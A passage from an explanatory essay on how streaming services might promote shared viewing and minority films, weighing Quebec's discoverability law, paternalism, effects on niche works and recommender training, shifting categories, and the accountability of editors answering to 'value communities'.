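Quebec's law could produce better data. The minister can demand non-personal information about what people consume, and must report on it at least every three years. If platforms supplied the number of different viewers for each title, statisticians could calculate the average number of titles that any two people have both watched, by squaring the share of the population that watched each title and adding up the results. However, the law gives nobody a right of access to the documents containing this information, so outside researchers would depend on what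 the minister chose to publish.

### Deciding what is good for other people

Promoting a film because viewers ought to know about it looks paternalistic, since someone else is making a judgement on their behalf. Supporters can reply that no homepage is neutral, because services already decide what to show, sometimes for commercial reasons, and that users can scroll past a promoted film. This reply is only partly convincing. Personalisation is at least meant to predict what each person would choose, and editors don't gain a right to influence people in another direction just because companies already influence them.

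A better reply to the objection depends on why the service promotes the film. Ana and Ben would both prefer to watch the comedy together, so steering them both towards it helps them get what they want. The objection is much stronger against the democratic case for exposing people to minority cultures whether or not they would choose it. Even then, the service may be promoting the film to benefit others, as in Hall's argument about minorities. It is then asking viewers to contribute a little to other people's lives, much as a government does through taxes. People can reasonably disagree about whether a streaming service should ask for this.

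An opt-out would make a common slot less intrusive but would also reduce shared exposure. If 20% of users turned the slot off, both users in 64% of pairs would still see it.

### Niche tastes and new works

If repeated promotion tires people who already know a category well, a service could let them skip works they have seen.

The effect on other niche works is harder to avoid. If a service gives the same minority film one of the ten places on a million homepages, that film gains a million appearances and other works lose a million. Many of the displaced works would differ from person to person, and they would include obscure ones that lose some of the few well-matched viewers they depend on.

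Promotion can even harm the film it is meant to help, for the same reason that YouTube Music's boost to new releases soon faded. If a service shows a Senegalese film to everyone and most people ignore it, the recommender may rank the film lower and stop showing it to people who would love it. Engineers could prevent this by leaving responses to the common slot out of the training data.

### Categories that don't stay fixed

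Promoting films by women or from West Africa requires someone to decide which films those are. Critics object that such labels treat complicated identities as fixed and reduce works to their makers' backgrounds. Ferraro and colleagues share this concern, but their own tests had to use the labels in their datasets, including categories for directors' gender and country of production. A film that a Senegalese director makes in France could easily end up in the wrong category.

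Their solution is for editors to revise the categories as understanding changes. This conflicts with their aim of tracking commonality over the years. If editors expand the category of West African film to include directors living abroad, its score could change even though the recommendations stay the same. To compare scores across years, a service would have to keep its old recommendation lists and recalculate past scores whenever editors changed a definition.

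### Whom the editors answer to

Ferraro and colleagues want editors to answer to "value communities" rather than rely on personal taste alone. These are groups of people who share a cultural interest and have varying expertise in it. An editor for West African film might consult film-makers, critics and fans, who would disagree and change their minds over time. The editor's authority would come from their relationship with this community.

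This is a good way to decide which West African films to promote, because enthusiasts usually know more about them than an engineer or a minister does. It helps much less in deciding whether a West African film or a Polish one should get next week's slot. Each community has a reason to prefer its own films, and most of the people who would see the result belong to neither. An editor could be fully accountable to lovers of a genre and still have no obligation to the millions of other people who see the film on their homepages.

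The proposal also leaves open practical questions, such as who appoints the editors, who counts as a member of a community and how members could remove an editor they no longer trusted. It has not been tested with real editors either. Ferraro and colleagues filled that role themselves in their experiments and left the effect of real editors' choices to future work.

Communities could nominate works while a body that answers to the whole public divides up the slots. A public broadcaster could do this because it is meant to be independent of the state, although Ferraro and colleagues admit that such independence may be "fragile or imperfectly achieved". The communities would supply the expertise, and the broadcaster would have to defend its choices between them in public.

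Quebec's law gives more of this power to politicians. It concerns language, not opinions, which limits the danger of propaganda. But the government decides what counts as original French-language content and how much of it platforms must offer, and it can approve separate agreements with individual companies. Companies can contest registration decisions and fines before a tribunal. Otherwise, courts can review the minister's actions only on questions of jurisdiction, according to the text from the Québec Official Publisher.
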